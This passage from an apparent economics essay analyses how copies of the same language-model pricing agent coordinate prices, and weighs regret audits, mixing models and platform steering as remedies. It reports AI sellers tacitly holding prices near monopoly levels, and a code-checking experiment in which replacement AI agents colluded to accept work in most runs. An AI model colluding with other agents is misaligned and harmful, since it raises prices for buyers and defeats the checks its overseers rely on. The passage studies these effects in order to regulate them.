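The models matched nearly as often without a reason to match as with one, while people chose almost at random until they had a reason. On a question with five options, a score of 2.21 means that two answers agree 44 percent of the time, compared with 24 percent at the human score of 1.20. Aharon and colleagues also found that models from one family matched more often than a mixture of families. Choosing from a short list is much simpler than pricing a product, but the identical opening prices in Lee's markets suggest that the tendency extends to pricing.

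Copies of the same program can also wrongly learn that cutting prices is a mistake. Arunachaleswaran and colleagues cite work by Hansen and co-authors on identical programs that make no random choices. Such programs try the same prices at the same time, so neither ever learns what it would gain by undercutting the other. Suppose both charge 1.925 in the duopoly and then both try 1.66 in the same round. Each earns 29.2 instead of 33.75 and learns not to cut its price, although a seller that cut alone would have earned 41.17.

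Bans on messages or retaliation don't cover any of this, and neither does a limit on data about rivals. A ban on the price of 3.00 would, but it would be an ordinary price cap. A rule against choosing as its copies would is hard for an agent to follow, because it usually can't know who else runs the same model, and the price it would have to avoid is the one it considers best. A seller that opened at 3.00 as the only Gemini user in town would have done the same thing without matching anybody.

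A rule on regret does better, because it applies regardless of why the sellers chose the same price. Four sellers at 3.00 each earn about 3.4 per 100 buyers, while a seller that cut its price to 1.80 on its own would earn about 54. Any audit of regret would detect that difference if it had enough data. Requiring each seller to draw its experimental prices independently would also stop the copies from all trying the same prices at the same time.

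But regret rules take many rounds to work, and copies of the same model can match each other's prices in the first round. Four builders who each ask the same model for a bid on a single school would leave no record from which to calculate regret. Also, an agent that knows its rival is identical can reasonably expect the rival to cut its price if it does, so a price of 1.925 looks better than 1.66. To obey the rule, though, the agent has to calculate as if its own choice revealed nothing about its rival's.

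A supplier can also link copies of its model by training it on customers' queries. What the model learns from one shop might then reach the agent of the shop next door. Fish and colleagues could rule this out in their experiments because the suppliers did not train their models on the agents' queries.

### Changing the group instead

If no rule on each agent is enough, a regulator can try to change the mix of agents. Keppo and colleagues suggest encouraging sellers to use different algorithms, and checking in merger reviews whether a deal would give more sellers the same pricing objectives. The best evidence for this approach is Lee's market with four different models, where prices came close to competitive levels.

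Diversity is difficult to turn into a rule, though. If four shops have all bought the same model, it isn't clear which of them should have to change. To avoid the problem themselves, they would need to tell each other which software they use, and antitrust authorities usually discourage competitors from sharing information about pricing. A regulator could keep a confidential register instead, but it would also need to know which mixtures of models keep prices down. Gemini and Claude sellers together charged slightly more than the monopoly price, and results for other mixtures could soon be out of date because companies replace their models every few months.

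Replacing one agent after coordination has begun may not stop it. In the code-checking game that Cahyono studied, a fresh agent of a different model replaced one of the two colluding agents. While the reward for accepting work continued, the new pair colluded within five episodes in 69 of 90 runs. In all six combinations of models, this happened more often than it did with two fresh agents.

Adding a seller can help if it behaves differently from the existing ones, as Garra's random third seller did. Adding another copy of the same agent may not help, since prices rose after Keppo and colleagues added a third seller. Four sellers may not be enough either. Lee's four Claude sellers charged 1.91 on average, four-fifths of the way from the competitive price to the monopoly price.

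The remaining option is to change how buyers find sellers. Keppo and colleagues cite two examples. Johnson, Rhodes and Wildenbeest show that an online platform can destabilise collusion by steering buyers towards cheaper sellers, and Brero and co-authors design platform rules against collusion. A platform can steer buyers without knowing sellers' costs or deciding whether anyone has coordinated.

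An extreme version in our duopoly would show buyers only the cheaper offer. If both sellers charge 1.70, either can then double its profit by cutting its price by a cent. The threat of a price war also becomes more severe, because competition now pushes prices down to cost. With both effects, sellers need a discount factor of at least 0.50 to hold a price of 1.70, compared with 0.17 without the rule. This makes coordination harder, but most businesses are more patient than a discount factor of 0.50 requires.

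Such a rule takes away buyers' choice between two different products. In this market, hiding one product is as bad for buyers as raising both prices by 17 cents, so they gain only if prices fall by more than that. A milder rule that ranks the cheaper seller first would preserve more choice but give sellers less reason to undercut. Keppo and colleagues note that researchers designed these platform rules with Q-learners in mind, and language-model agents may respond differently.

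Petrol stations have no platform that could steer their customers, and where a platform does exist, it has its own interests. In the duopoly, a platform that takes a percentage of each sale earns the most when both sellers charge about 1.73. Its commission is then 6.5 percent higher than at the competitive price, so it would earn less if it steered prices down to that level.
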